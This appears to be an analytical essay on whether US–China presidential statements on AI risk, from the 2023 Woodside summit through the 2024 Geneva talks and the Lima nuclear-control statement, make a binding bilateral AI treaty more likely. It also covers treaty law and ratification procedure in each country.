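# US–China leaders' statements on AI risk and what they say about the chances of a treaty

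## What leaders' statements are and how one could foretell a treaty

Since November 2023, the presidents of the United States and China have said at several meetings that artificial intelligence (AI) carries risks the two countries should address together. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping began these discussions, and Donald Trump has since discussed AI with Xi. The two governments have affirmed one common position, that a human being and not a machine should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. They have not yet announced a bilateral treaty on AI.

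Most of the companies that build the most capable AI systems are in the US or China, so rules that left out either country would cover only part of the technology. People who want rules that bind both therefore look for signs of them at summits. They have some reason for hope, because Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev issued a statement in Geneva in November 1985 and signed the INF Treaty two years later. That treaty eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. But much of what leaders say at summits never becomes law.

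### From a remark to a treaty

A leader-level statement is anything the two heads of state say at a meeting or on a call, or anything officials say the two leaders agreed to there. These statements vary widely in weight, depending mostly on who wrote the words down and who accepted them.

The weakest kind of statement is a remark that one side reports afterwards. The day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said on CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI in general, not just for systems beyond human ability.) Outsiders cannot check such a remark, and the other government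 can choose not to dispute it even if it never agreed.

A readout is firmer because it is one government's own written account of a meeting and so commits that government to some wording, though the other side has not signed it and may contradict it. Two governments' readouts of the same meeting often differ widely. When Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, Trump described the results to reporters on his plane, and China's commerce ministry published its own document. Euro2day's *Εμπορική εκεχειρία ενός έτους συμφώνησαν Τραμπ-Σι* noted that Chinese state media did not report Xi directly confirming the deals. A reader can speak of agreement with any confidence only where such accounts overlap.

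Sometimes the two governments deliberately put the same sentence in their readouts. After Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, the White House wrote of the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and an official Chinese summary echoed the point, as Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reported. Each government still chooses the rest of its own readout, whereas a joint statement is a single text that both governments negotiate and issue, so diplomats from both sides have accepted every clause. Even so, a joint statement usually has no legal force.

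A non-binding memorandum goes further in practical terms, since named officials sign it and it typically sets out who will do what. The parties make clear that it creates no legal duty, so a government that ignores it breaks a promise but not the law.

Two forms above that line are binding. The US Constitution requires a two-thirds Senate vote for a treaty, while an executive agreement is one the president concludes without that vote. Both have the same standing under international law. The ladder ranks all these forms by legal weight, which is only loosely tied to their effect. A memorandum with exact numbers and dates could restrain a government more than a treaty that states only good intentions.

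### What makes an agreement binding

International lawyers take their definition of a treaty from Article 2 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (copy held by UNHCR, the UN refugee agency). It defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is "governed by international law", whether it consists of one document or several related ones, and "whatever its particular designation".

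Under this definition, a treaty must be in writing, so an agreement that exists only in an official's recollection on television does not count. A treaty can consist of several documents, so an exchange of letters between two ministers could be one, even without a ceremony. Whether a document is binding doesn't depend on whether it is called a "memorandum" or a "pact". Lawyers read the phrase about international law as a question of whether the two governments meant to create legal obligations or only to declare a policy. Below, "treaty" has this wide sense except where the discussion is about Senate consent.

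Intent to conclude a treaty leaves observable evidence. Under China's 1990 Law on the Procedure of the Conclusion of Treaties (*中华人民共和国缔结条约程序法*, in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' text), the ministry collects China's treaties in an official series and registers them with the United Nations. A bilateral treaty must also be written in both Chinese and the other country's official language, with both texts equally authentic, though the law allows a single common language for some technical agreements. The two governments therefore could not keep using separate vocabularies for AI, as they can in readouts, and would have to agree on matching terms in Chinese and English.

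### How each country ratifies

In international law, ratification is the act by which a state gives its final consent to a treaty's obligations, though in everyday speech the word means a vote in a parliament. Each country has its own procedure for reaching that consent.

The United States has two main ways to enter international agreements, treaties and executive agreements, and the Constitution gives the executive branch primary responsibility for both, according to *International Law and Agreements*, an overview for Congress (Mulligan, 2023). A treaty binds the United States only after the Senate consents by a two-thirds majority, which is 67 votes if every senator takes part. An executive agreement does not need that vote, though Congress may authorise one by ordinary legislation (Congressional Research Service, 2015, an earlier edition of the overview).

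Presidents have made far more executive agreements than treaties, which need the consent of two thirds of the Senate. The ALI Adviser, a site of the American Law Institute, cites a State Department count of 11,698 executive agreements and 702 treaties from 1939 to 1989, which makes about 94 percent of the total executive agreements. Treaties have become even rarer since then. An agreement on AI would probably follow the same pattern, so the difficulty of finding 67 senators is a smaller obstacle than it looks. Arms control is a partial exception. Under the Arms Control and Disarmament Act, a president needs either a two-thirds vote in the Senate or an act of Congress to limit American armaments in a militarily significant way, and a serious limit on military AI might fall under that rule.

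The American Society of International Law's *International Agreements and U.S. Law* explains that American courts apply an agreement's provisions as domestic law only if they are "self-executing" or if legislation or a similar act has put them into effect. If the president promised that American companies would submit their models for testing, a court therefore probably couldn't hold a company to that promise without a statute. Congress can also pass a law that overrides an earlier treaty. This would put the United States in breach of its obligation to the other country, so American courts try hard to read the law and the treaty as compatible.

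In China, the State Council, which is the central government, concludes treaties. A ministry makes a recommendation and drafts the Chinese text, and the State Council examines it before anyone signs in the country's or the government's name. After signature, the Standing Committee of China's legislature, the National People's Congress (NPC), decides whether to ratify "treaties and important agreements". These include political treaties, treaties that conflict with existing Chinese law, and any that the parties have agreed must be ratified. The president then ratifies according to the committee's decision. Some lesser agreements need only the State Council's approval, and the rest are filed. These lesser agreements are China's counterpart to the US executive agreement, so both governments could choose the quicker procedure.

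These rules are old but still current. The *全国人大常委会２０２６年度立法工作计划* (2026), the NPC Standing Committee's legislative plan for the year, contains no revision of the 1990 law. It lists legislation on the "healthy development" of AI among the projects for preparatory study. Once China has more AI law, a foreign agreement will be more likely to conflict with it, and an agreement that did would have to go to the Standing Committee.

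Ratification by the Standing Committee of China's legislature would not slow a treaty much. China signed the convention founding the International Organization for Mediation on 30 May 2025, and its ratification was already on the agenda for the committee's session of 24 to 27 June, according to NPC Observer (2025), a site that follows the Chinese legislature. The decision that matters comes earlier, within the Communist Party. Regulations in force since January 2023 require officials to report treaties that touch vital national interests, including security, to the party's Central Committee before concluding them, according to Xinhua's *China rolls out regulations on concluding treaties* (2022). An AI treaty would almost certainly fall into that category. If Xi wants one, Chinese ratification is close to a formality. On the American side, it is uncertain whether the president would want a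 treaty and whether Congress would pass any legislation it required.

### Four ways a statement might matter

An agreement between two presidents on a sentence does not by itself start any of this machinery. The sentence may still bear on the chances of a treaty in at least four ways, not all in the same direction.

A leaders' statement may reveal a shared interest. China had never before made the statement on nuclear weapons and AI that Xi made with Biden in Lima, according to *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024), an NPR report carried by KIOS. A government that says something new has presumably considered whether it can accept the consequences, so observers learn where a bargain might be possible. On this account, any treaty would result from an interest the two countries already shared, not from the statement itself.

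A statement can also give officials a mandate. Civil servants in rival governments have good reason not to explore concessions on their own initiative, and their leader's backing protects them. Chinese ministries routinely cite this backing. In September 2026 the commerce ministry described economic talks that included a first dialogue on AI as "guided by the important consensus between the two heads of state", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Board of Trade gives an idea of how long it takes to act on a mandate. Trump and Xi agreed to create this joint body in May 2026, it began operating in late September, and its agriculture group first met on 23 and 24 November, according to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). The first meeting on farm trade thus came six months after the leaders' agreement, even though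 the subject has plenty of experienced negotiators.

According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November 2026 that he expected the AI dialogue to involve exchanging "best practices" for testing advanced models before their release. Officials with those instructions can compare methods for years without drafting a rule. A negotiating mandate is stronger because it instructs named officials to negotiate a stated subject, ideally by a stated date.

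Embarrassment can also hold leaders to their public promises. A leader who breaks one loses standing with voters, colleagues or other governments, which political scientists call an audience cost. This works only if people can tell that the promise has been broken, which is hard when the promise is vague. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the Shenzhen understanding on military AI would work in practice or how anyone would monitor compliance. Either government could therefore depart from it and deny having done so.

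Finally, a statement may replace action. Two leaders under pressure to do something about AI can issue a reassuring statement and get credit for it without restricting their companies or armed forces. In September 2026, Trump agreed with Xi on a system for alerting each other to AI incidents, and said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. He may simply have wanted the alerts and not the rules. But when a statement relieves pressure that might have produced a treaty, it makes a treaty less likely, even if it sounds like progress.

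Endorsing human control of AI is weak evidence that a leader means to negotiate, because a leader who only wants to look responsible can also endorse it without giving anything up. Actions that require a sacrifice, such as admitting inspectors or halting a weapons programme, are much better evidence because an insincere leader would rather avoid them.

### The question, and the statements to be weighed

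Does a leader-level statement raise the probability of binding US–China rules on AI, by how much, and over what period?

"Binding rules" here means a written agreement, governed by international law, that obliges both countries to do or refrain from something in developing or using AI. A text that only arranges further meetings does not count. The alert system of September 2026 would count if a signed agreement made the warnings a legal duty. A UN convention that bound both countries would count as much as a bilateral treaty. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that when the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesperson was asked in September 2026 whether the AI dialogue with Washington would be a sufficient framework for global governance, the spokesperson replied that China wants the UN to be the main channel.

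Forecasters can measure how much a leaders' statement changes the chance of a treaty by comparing their estimate with the one they would have given the day before. The change depends on how much more often such statements appear when a treaty is coming than when none is (the likelihood ratio). A statement can be useful to a forecaster even if it doesn't cause a treaty, since better relations can produce both. But a diplomat deciding whether to use a summit to obtain a statement needs to know whether the statement itself would make a treaty more likely.

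A forecast of a treaty needs a deadline, because without one it can never be proved wrong. A natural deadline is two years from the statement to signature, the interval between the Geneva summit and the INF Treaty. Five years is more lenient and leaves time for a change of president.

The statements on AI come from six meetings between the leaders. The officials' talks in Geneva should be considered with these statements, because the talks were the first step to follow.

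- 15 November 2023, Woodside, California: Biden and Xi, on holding government talks about AI
- May 2024, Geneva: the first such talks, between officials
- 16 November 2024, Lima: Biden and Xi, on human control over the use of nuclear weapons
- October 2025, Busan, South Korea: Trump and Xi, on trade and chips
- May 2026, Beijing: Trump and Xi
- September 2026, Washington: Trump and Xi, on an AI dialogue and an incident channel
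- 19 November 2026, Shenzhen: Trump and Xi, on human control and military AI

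## Woodside, November 2023: the agreement to hold talks on AI

Biden and Xi met on 15 November 2023 at Filoli, a country estate in Woodside, California, while leaders from around the Pacific gathered in nearby San Francisco. They had not spoken for a year, during which the United States had shot down a Chinese balloon and senior contacts had largely lapsed. Pacific Forum, a foreign policy institute in Honolulu, dates the first signs of summit preparations to early September.

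AI was a late addition to the public agenda. Six days before the meeting, two American officials briefed reporters in the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials* (2023). They discussed Ukraine, climate, narcotics and many other topics without mentioning AI. When a Reuters reporter asked whether AI would come up, along with fentanyl and detained Americans, one official said it was possible. The officials also played down hopes of "a long list of outcomes or deliverables".

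Both governments had reasons to discuss AI. Xi had announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October, Biden had signed an executive order on AI on 30 October, and both countries had sent delegations to the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park at the start of November.

### The pledge that the press expected

Four days before the summit, the South China Morning Post reported that the presidents were about to promise a ban on AI in autonomous weapons, such as drones, and in the control and deployment of nuclear warheads. Such a ban would have been a much bigger result than an agreement to hold talks. The article, *Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons* by Patrick, Magnier and Wang, relied on two unnamed sources.

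Close observers of US–China relations did not expect a pledge. Bishop (2023) wrote in *Xi-Biden meeting expectations and propaganda preparations*, an issue of his China newsletter, that he "would be shocked if they go so far as a pledge", though he had heard of a possible working group. Semafor's *U.S. and China will likely set up a channel for talks* (2023), published the same day, correctly predicted the outcome, reporting that people familiar with the matter expected a formal channel for discussion with at least some officials taking part.

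The part about drones was always unlikely. Mark MacCarthy of the Brookings Institution told Semafor that both armed forces had used autonomous drones for some time, and he doubted they would give them up just because AI powered them. Defining an autonomous weapon was also a problem. According to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI 'risk and safety' talks with China* (2023), China tends to count a weapon as autonomous only if no human oversees it and nobody can switch it off once it is running. A ban on weapons of that kind would hardly have restricted the Chinese military.

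A nuclear pledge seemed more plausible. Joe Wang, a former National Security Council staffer, told Breaking Defense that "even the craziest dictator can probably agree" on keeping AI away from control of nuclear weapons. But the United States had just struggled to win support for the same idea from friendlier governments. Its Political Declaration on military AI, a non-binding text it had promoted since February 2023, originally included a commitment to human control over nuclear decisions. Two days before the summit, the State Department's Bonnie Jenkins explained that the United States had removed the commitment to avoid discouraging other states from endorsing the declaration.

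The Woodside meeting produced no pledge of either kind. The two governments did not adopt their sentence on human control of nuclear weapons until they met in Lima a year later. The newspaper's sources may have mistaken a proposal for a settled text. A forecaster who had raised the odds of binding rules because of that report would have had to lower them again within the week.

### Two readouts and one shared phrase

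The presidents issued no joint statement on AI, so what they agreed has to be pieced together from each government's account. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), the leaders "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" and to "improve AI safety through U.S.-China government talks". According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), they agreed to strengthen dialogue and cooperation "in various areas including China-U.S. government talks on AI". The same sentence also mentions the new working group on narcotics.

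In the American sentence, the purpose of the talks is to make AI safer, and their subject is limited to "advanced" systems. The Chinese sentence lists the talks as one of several examples of cooperation. The words "risk" and "safety" do not appear beside AI in the Chinese readout. The only point both governments put in writing was that they would hold government talks about AI.

The two texts match closely elsewhere, so translation doesn't explain the gap between them on AI. The passages on climate are almost identical, and both governments promised "a significant further increase in scheduled passenger flights early next year". Diplomats had evidently agreed on that wording, but on AI they either did not try to agree or failed.

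The rest of the Chinese readout suggests that China might have wanted to discuss export controls. Xi named AI, with climate change, as an emerging area of common interest, and then complained that American export controls were "stifling China's technological progress". The United States had tightened its controls on advanced chips only a month earlier. According to Semafor, Bishop had heard that Beijing wanted an AI working group as a place "to complain about tech controls". Biden told Xi that he would continue to prevent advanced American technology from being used against US security. The two governments could therefore have entered the talks wanting to discuss different things.

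Chinese officials also kept the talks apart from military business. In *Wang Yi Gives a Readout on the Common Understandings and Outcomes* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023), the foreign minister sorted more than 20 results under headings, placing the AI talks next to climate under global governance, and narcotics and military contacts under security. He had earlier told reporters that the presidents discussed AI as one of several global challenges, along with Ukraine and the Middle East (*Wang Yi Speaks to the Press about the Summit Meeting*, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023). The official news agency covered the agreement in a separate story, *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (Xinhua, 2023), but it is two sentences long and gives no topic or date for the talks.

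Biden was a little more specific. In the White House's *The President's News Conference in Woodside, California* (2023), he announced that "we're going to get our experts together to discuss risk and safety issues" in AI, though this is only one side's description of the plan. Pacific Forum overstated the agreement in its review of the period, describing a working group that would set rules to keep unsupervised AI from commanding critical weapons, especially nuclear ones. Neither readout mentions such a plan.

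### What the same summit delivered on other subjects

Biden announced the agreement on AI third, after those on narcotics and military communication. A senior American official told the Associated Press (2023) that the fentanyl agreement was the most important. Narcotics and military communication are useful comparisons for AI because the same leaders made all three promises on the same day. The dates below come from Pacific Forum and the White House's *Background Press Call on APNSA Jake Sullivan's Meeting* (2024), a briefing held ten weeks after the summit.

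| Subject | First steps after the summit | Who acted | Time after the summit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcotics | Removal of a Chinese police institute from a US trade blacklist, 16 November 2023 | US Commerce Department | 1 day |
| Military communication | Video call, 21 December 2023 | Generals Charles Q. Brown and Liu Zhenli | 5 weeks |
| Military communication | Defense Policy Coordination Talks, early January 2024 | The two defence ministries | About 7 weeks |
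| Narcotics | Working group, with its launch set for 30 January 2024 | Officials from several agencies | 11 weeks |
| AI | First government talks, May 2024 | Officials of both governments | 6 months |

The agreement on narcotics was an exchange. China wanted its police ministry's Institute of Forensic Science off the blacklist, where the Commerce Department had placed it in 2020 over the surveillance of Uyghurs. The United States wanted China to act against companies that sold the ingredients of fentanyl. China warned its whole chemical industry about criminal liability and, for the first time in nearly three years, reported incidents to the International Narcotics Control Board's database. In late January an American official told reporters that China had closed a number of companies and that seizures of these chemicals had fallen at some US airports. The official had an interest in showing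 that the deal was working, and seizures at a few airports are weak evidence about the trade in these chemicals as a whole, but both governments had clearly acted on the agreement.

Military contacts resumed quickly because they had existed until August 2022, when China cut them off in protest at Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. In the military affairs section of *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting* (Huang, Kardon and Sheehan, 2023), Isaac Kardon argued that China has long withheld such contacts to show displeasure and later offered their return as a concession. The generals' call resumed an earlier practice, but by late January, talks on safety at sea and calls between regional commanders and between defence ministers were still only planned.

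Results on other subjects were mixed. Direct flights rose from 12 a week in April 2023 to 70 by around the end of the year, compared with 345 before the pandemic. Pacific Forum notes that a further increase depended on Chinese airlines agreeing to an American condition that they avoid Russian airspace. Officials had met to discuss nuclear arms control on 7 November 2023, a week before the summit, and the presidents endorsed further consultations. A year later those talks had stalled, and a senior American official had publicly complained about China's response, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. The arms control talks are probably the closest parallel to the AI talks, because they also concerned a strategic technology and had no agreed goal.

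The summit could lead to action within days when each side had something to give, and within weeks when an old channel only needed reopening. But on AI, neither side had offered a concession, and there was no earlier government channel to revive.

### A promise to talk

The Woodside sentence on AI falls well short of a negotiating mandate. The presidents named no officials, set no date, and chose no topic for the talks narrower than AI itself. Either government could have kept the promise by attending one meeting, without proposing or conceding anything.

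It wasn't clear who would attend for China. Matt Sheehan, who wrote the part on AI in *Three Takeaways*, pointed out that the Cyberspace Administration of China had written most of the country's AI rules and led the drafting of Xi's initiative, while the Ministry of Science and Technology had led the delegation to Bletchley Park. The two had different concerns and expertise, so the choice between them would partly decide what the talks were about.

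Sheehan called the result a "modest deliverable" and advised the United States not to aim first for a binding agreement. He thought domestic regulation would do more than any treaty to determine whether companies built AI safely, and that officials should start by learning how the other country's rules worked and exchanging best practices. Bessent still described the talks in similar terms three years later. Before the summit, Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment told Breaking Defense that the two sides "may not be there yet" on a formal AI agreement. Zoe Liu of the Council on Foreign Relations told the Associated Press that the summit's agreements would not change the structural problems between the countries but would open the way to working-level discussions, which she thought mattered more. The Washington Times (2023) reported the next day that Biden's critics at home said the Chinese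 government could not be trusted on AI at all.

Woodside arguably deserves more credit. Sheehan told Semafor that, from what he had heard, American diplomats had approached China about military AI before and felt that the Chinese side was not seriously engaging. After Woodside, Chinese officials would have found it awkward to refuse talks that their president had said would take place. This fits the idea that leaders' statements work by giving officials permission. But a forecaster could reasonably have become much more confident of a first meeting within the year while hardly changing the odds of binding rules.

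### The road to the first meeting

Wang Yi and Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, met in Bangkok for more than 12 hours on 26 and 27 January 2024 to follow up on the summit. The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting* (2024) says they discussed "next steps towards holding a U.S.-China dialogue on AI in the spring". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi Holds Meetings with U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2024) is firmer about the form. It records an agreement to hold the first meeting of an "inter-governmental dialogue mechanism" that spring, which implies a series of meetings. Again, only the American side described the content. An official told reporters that both governments wanted to discuss the safety and risks of advanced AI.

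No one gave a more precise time for the AI talks than the season. The American official acknowledged that no day had been set yet, and The Diplomat (2024) contrasted this "nebulous" timing with the fixed date for the narcotics group. Magnier, in *China-US talks in Bangkok yield 'useful' discussions on Taiwan, other issues*, nonetheless reported progress towards a dialogue on the responsible use of AI.

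Biden and Xi discussed AI again by phone on 2 April, along with narcotics and military communication, according to NY1 (2024). Their officials met in Geneva the following month.

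## Geneva, May 2024: the first government talks on AI

The talks that Biden and Xi had promised at Woodside took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Officials met behind closed doors, and each government published its own summary the next day. The two governments issued no joint statement and set no date for another meeting.

### The delegations and the agenda

Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center led the American delegation. Chhabra was the National Security Council's senior director for technology, and Center was the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. Officials from the Commerce Department, which administers most American export controls, also attended, according to the White House. *Managing the Sino-American AI Race*, a Project Syndicate essay published later that year, points out that Chhabra and Center worked mainly on technology policy, not on relations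 with China.

Their counterpart, Yang Tao, headed the Chinese foreign ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs, so he dealt with the United States whatever the subject. The Chinese readout, which Geopolitechs published in Chinese and English, lists officials from the science and industry ministries, the state planning agency, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's central foreign affairs office, which Wang Yi directs. Before the talks, Sheehan had wondered whether the internet regulator or the science ministry would represent China. Both sent officials, but Yang, a diplomat, led the delegation.

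Neither government listed its defence ministry among the participants, so the people who would have to carry out any limit on military AI were apparently absent. That made the meeting a poor place to negotiate such a limit.

Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss ‘AI Risk’* (2024) reports that senior American officials told reporters before the talks that the agenda was broad and included the risks of advanced AI, each country's domestic response to them, AI safety principles, and the role of international governance. According to BusinessLive's *US, China to discuss AI risks* (2024), the officials would not say whether nuclear weapons would be a priority, even though the State Department had been pressing China and Russia to match the American declaration that only humans would decide whether to use them.

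The officials were much clearer about what they would not do. They did not want a joint statement or any particular "deliverables", and they ruled out technical collaboration, including joint work on frontier research. American "technology protection policies", which include the export controls on advanced chips, were the subject that mattered most to China, and the officials said these were "not up for negotiation".

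### Two accounts of the meeting

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the talks | "Candid and constructive" | In-depth, professional and constructive |
| Subject | AI safety and risk management | AI risks, global governance and other matters of concern to each side |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | American "restrictions and pressure" on China in AI |
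| International aim | Global consensus on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | A global framework of rules, with the UN in the leading role |
| Next step | Keeping lines of communication open | Carrying out what the presidents had agreed near San Francisco |

Each government published only its own complaint. The US government did not explain in its account what misuse its delegation meant. Before the meeting, an American official told reporters that China's rapid deployment of AI in civilian, military and national security work often undermined the security of the United States and its allies, according to BusinessLive.

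The only common ground reported in the Chinese readout is that both sides recognised that AI brings opportunities as well as risks, which they could have agreed on without meeting. The American readout does not include even that. The Chinese readout also called the event the "first meeting" of an intergovernmental dialogue, implying that more would follow, while the White House affirmed only the need to keep talking.

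### What each side wanted

American participants have since described the talks more bluntly than the official account did. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the large US delegation arrived with high hopes and soon lost them. According to the newspaper's *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese delegates treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Center told NPR that the Chinese were professional and courteous but "decided to play for geopolitical advantage" (WVIA, *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit*, 2026).

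Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, attributes the failure to a mismatch between the delegations. He says the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. This oversimplifies a little, since the Chinese delegation also included officials from the agencies that regulate AI. But it was led by a diplomat responsible for relations with America, who would naturally have treated AI as one part of a larger dispute.

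China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) reports that China's representatives sought to reverse the tightening limits on technology transfers and suggested joint AI research and development projects. The Americans had ruled out both in their briefing before the meeting. The Chinese delegates may well have been using the talks to seek advantage, as Center says, but they were also being asked to discuss American concerns with no prospect of progress on China's.

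An obvious bargain was for the United States to ease its controls on AI chips and for China to commit to stronger safety measures. Singer says this "chips for safety" idea was rejected in 2024 and should be rejected again. The case against it is strong, because exported chips could strengthen China's armed forces and are hard to take back, while a promise to develop AI safely is easy to break and hard to check. Still, the narcotics agreement made at Woodside had moved quickly because each government gave the other something it wanted, and nobody in Geneva was offering a similar trade.

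Those who dealt with China disagree about whether China's indifference to extreme risks was sincere. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials were less convinced than Americans that artificial general intelligence (AI able to do any intellectual task a person can) deserved the focus. Warnings about losing control of such a system therefore struck them as abstract. According to the Project Syndicate essay, many Chinese experts similarly saw the risks as distant, while export controls were already hurting their industry. Some of them suspected that American talk of risk was a ploy to keep China in second place.

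Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and attended the talks, doubts that China was uninterested in such systems or ignorant of their dangers. He told the same newspaper that Chinese technologists follow American AI closely and that China lagged because it lacked computing power.

If Sullivan is right, more capable Chinese models could change Beijing's mind without any American concession. On Remler's account, China understood the danger in 2024 and was holding out for a better offer. Center leans towards Remler's view but said in September 2026 that more Chinese researchers now took the risks seriously and that China's leaders spoke of them more openly. Almost all the detailed testimony about the meeting comes from former American officials, who have some reason to blame the Chinese delegation for a disappointing result.

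### The missing second round

For a few months, both governments acted as if the talks would continue. Nathaniel Fick, the US ambassador for cyberspace and digital policy, said on 6 June that the United States was interested in more dialogue, according to China-US Focus. The two governments could, for example, share information on how they were aligning advanced AI systems with human values.

Sullivan met Wang Yi in China on 27 and 28 August and Xi the following day, and AI came up in both meetings. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024) records that the two sides agreed to hold a second round of government talks on AI "at an appropriate time". The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting with Chinese Communist Party* (2024), which covers the meetings with Wang,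 refers only to "next steps" on AI safety and risk. But Sullivan told reporters that the two sides had discussed "work towards another round" (White House, *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan in Press Conference*, 2024).

Both sides publicly acknowledged planning a second round, but it was not a priority for either. China's phrase, "an appropriate time", let it postpone the talks indefinitely without breaking its commitment. At the press conference, a Chinese reporter asked Sullivan what the administration hoped to achieve with China before its term ended in January. He named progress on narcotics, deeper military communication and several flashpoints to manage, but did not mention AI.

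The dispute that had soured the Geneva talks was still unresolved. Wang urged the United States to stop suppressing China in trade and technology. Sullivan defended the restrictions as narrow measures to protect national security, and told reporters afterwards that the two sides had not agreed on parts of the issue.

Neither government announced a second round before Biden left office in January 2025, and probably none took place. Sullivan would have known of one, but his essay arguing for more such talks, *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), describes only the Geneva session. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) refers to a "two-year halt" in official engagement on AI safety.

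A week after the Geneva meeting, *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, warned that a new Trump administration might suspend the talks. Sullivan says he urged Trump's incoming team to pick up the dialogue and found little interest. But that doesn't explain why there was no second round in the eight months between Geneva and Trump's inauguration. The American election may explain some of the delay, since China had little reason to start a new round with an administration that was about to leave.

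The Woodside promise led to one meeting between officials but not a second, even after Xi himself had discussed AI with Sullivan. This is a reason for forecasters to be cautious about treating an agreement to talk as the first stage of a negotiation.

### Why the United Nations was easier

The two governments got further at the UN General Assembly in 2024. The United States led the drafting of a resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development, which the Assembly adopted in March without a vote. China allowed this only after bargaining; an American official told reporters before Geneva that the United States had "negotiated very hard" with China over the text. China sponsored its own resolution on helping developing countries build their capacity to use AI in what it called a "non-discriminatory" environment.

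Such resolutions commit a government to much less than a bilateral agreement would. They are not legally binding, and these two dealt with economic development, which both countries say they support. Neither required the United States to license chip exports or China to open laboratories to inspectors. China could express its objection to American export controls by calling for an end to discrimination, and the United States could accept the phrase because it did not define discrimination or name a country responsible for it.

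At the UN, unlike in Geneva, the two countries were also trying to impress other governments. China wants the UN to take the lead on AI rules partly to keep American companies and the American government from dominating them, and partly to appeal to countries without large AI firms, according to China-US Focus. American officials were competing for the support of the same countries. Blocking a popular resolution on AI and development would have annoyed dozens of governments that both sides were trying to win over.

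The American official who described the bargaining at the UN also said that the two countries were "in a competition to shape the rules of the road", while exploring whether everyone could accept some of those rules. On that view, the two countries were competing through the resolutions as much as cooperating on them. RSIS noted that neither the Assembly's March resolution nor the recent international summits on AI had brought governments meaningfully closer to legally binding rules, especially on military AI. The resolutions are stronger evidence that the two countries can accept the same general principles than that either would accept a limit on its own conduct.

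### Was one meeting worth having?

Sullivan concedes in his essay that the Geneva talks produced no significant results, but he considers them an important step because they happened at all and because the two sides identified "critical areas of risk that required further work". RSIS valued the meeting as a precedent set at a time of tense relations. Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) called it a positive sign that the two powers could reduce misunderstandings, but wanted the United States to drop its technology restrictions.

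The Geneva talks had limited value as a precedent because nobody followed it for two years. The list of risks has the same weakness, since the governments held no second round to do the further work, and neither government's account of the meeting lists the areas they identified. Sullivan also helped design the policy he is defending.

A better argument for talks is that a government can learn from them even when they produce no agreement. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports former officials' view that talks on AI safety give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. The Americans probably learned less in Geneva than they had hoped if the Chinese delegates spent much of their time on export controls, but they did see how China would approach AI safety. Center advised the next negotiators to keep expectations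 low, to have a way of verifying whatever China agreed to, and to remember that the United States must lead in every part of AI. He thought a treaty to slow AI down was unlikely, but said the two countries might cooperate in small areas where both had an interest in reducing a specific security risk. Singer similarly wants future talks to concentrate on how to test models for extreme risks.

The Geneva talks may also have helped the two governments reach their later agreement on nuclear weapons. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), from Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, calls the results of the AI dialogue modest and the presidents' November 2024 statement on nuclear weapons the most significant advance. But Sullivan writes that the statement took more than a year to negotiate, so work on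 it had begun before the delegations met in Geneva.

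## Lima, November 2024: human control over the use of nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents on 16 November 2024, in Xi's hotel in Lima, where both were attending a summit of Pacific economies. Trump had won the American election eleven days earlier. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, observed that the American account of the meeting largely followed the one from Woodside. The Lima account added one notable point, on nuclear weapons.

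### The sentence in two languages

According to the White House, Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese foreign ministry's English text has "stressed" in place of "affirmed", but the rest of that wording is identical. Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* prints the two texts together. The governments' accounts matched on a principle in Lima, whereas at Woodside they had matched only on holding talks about AI.

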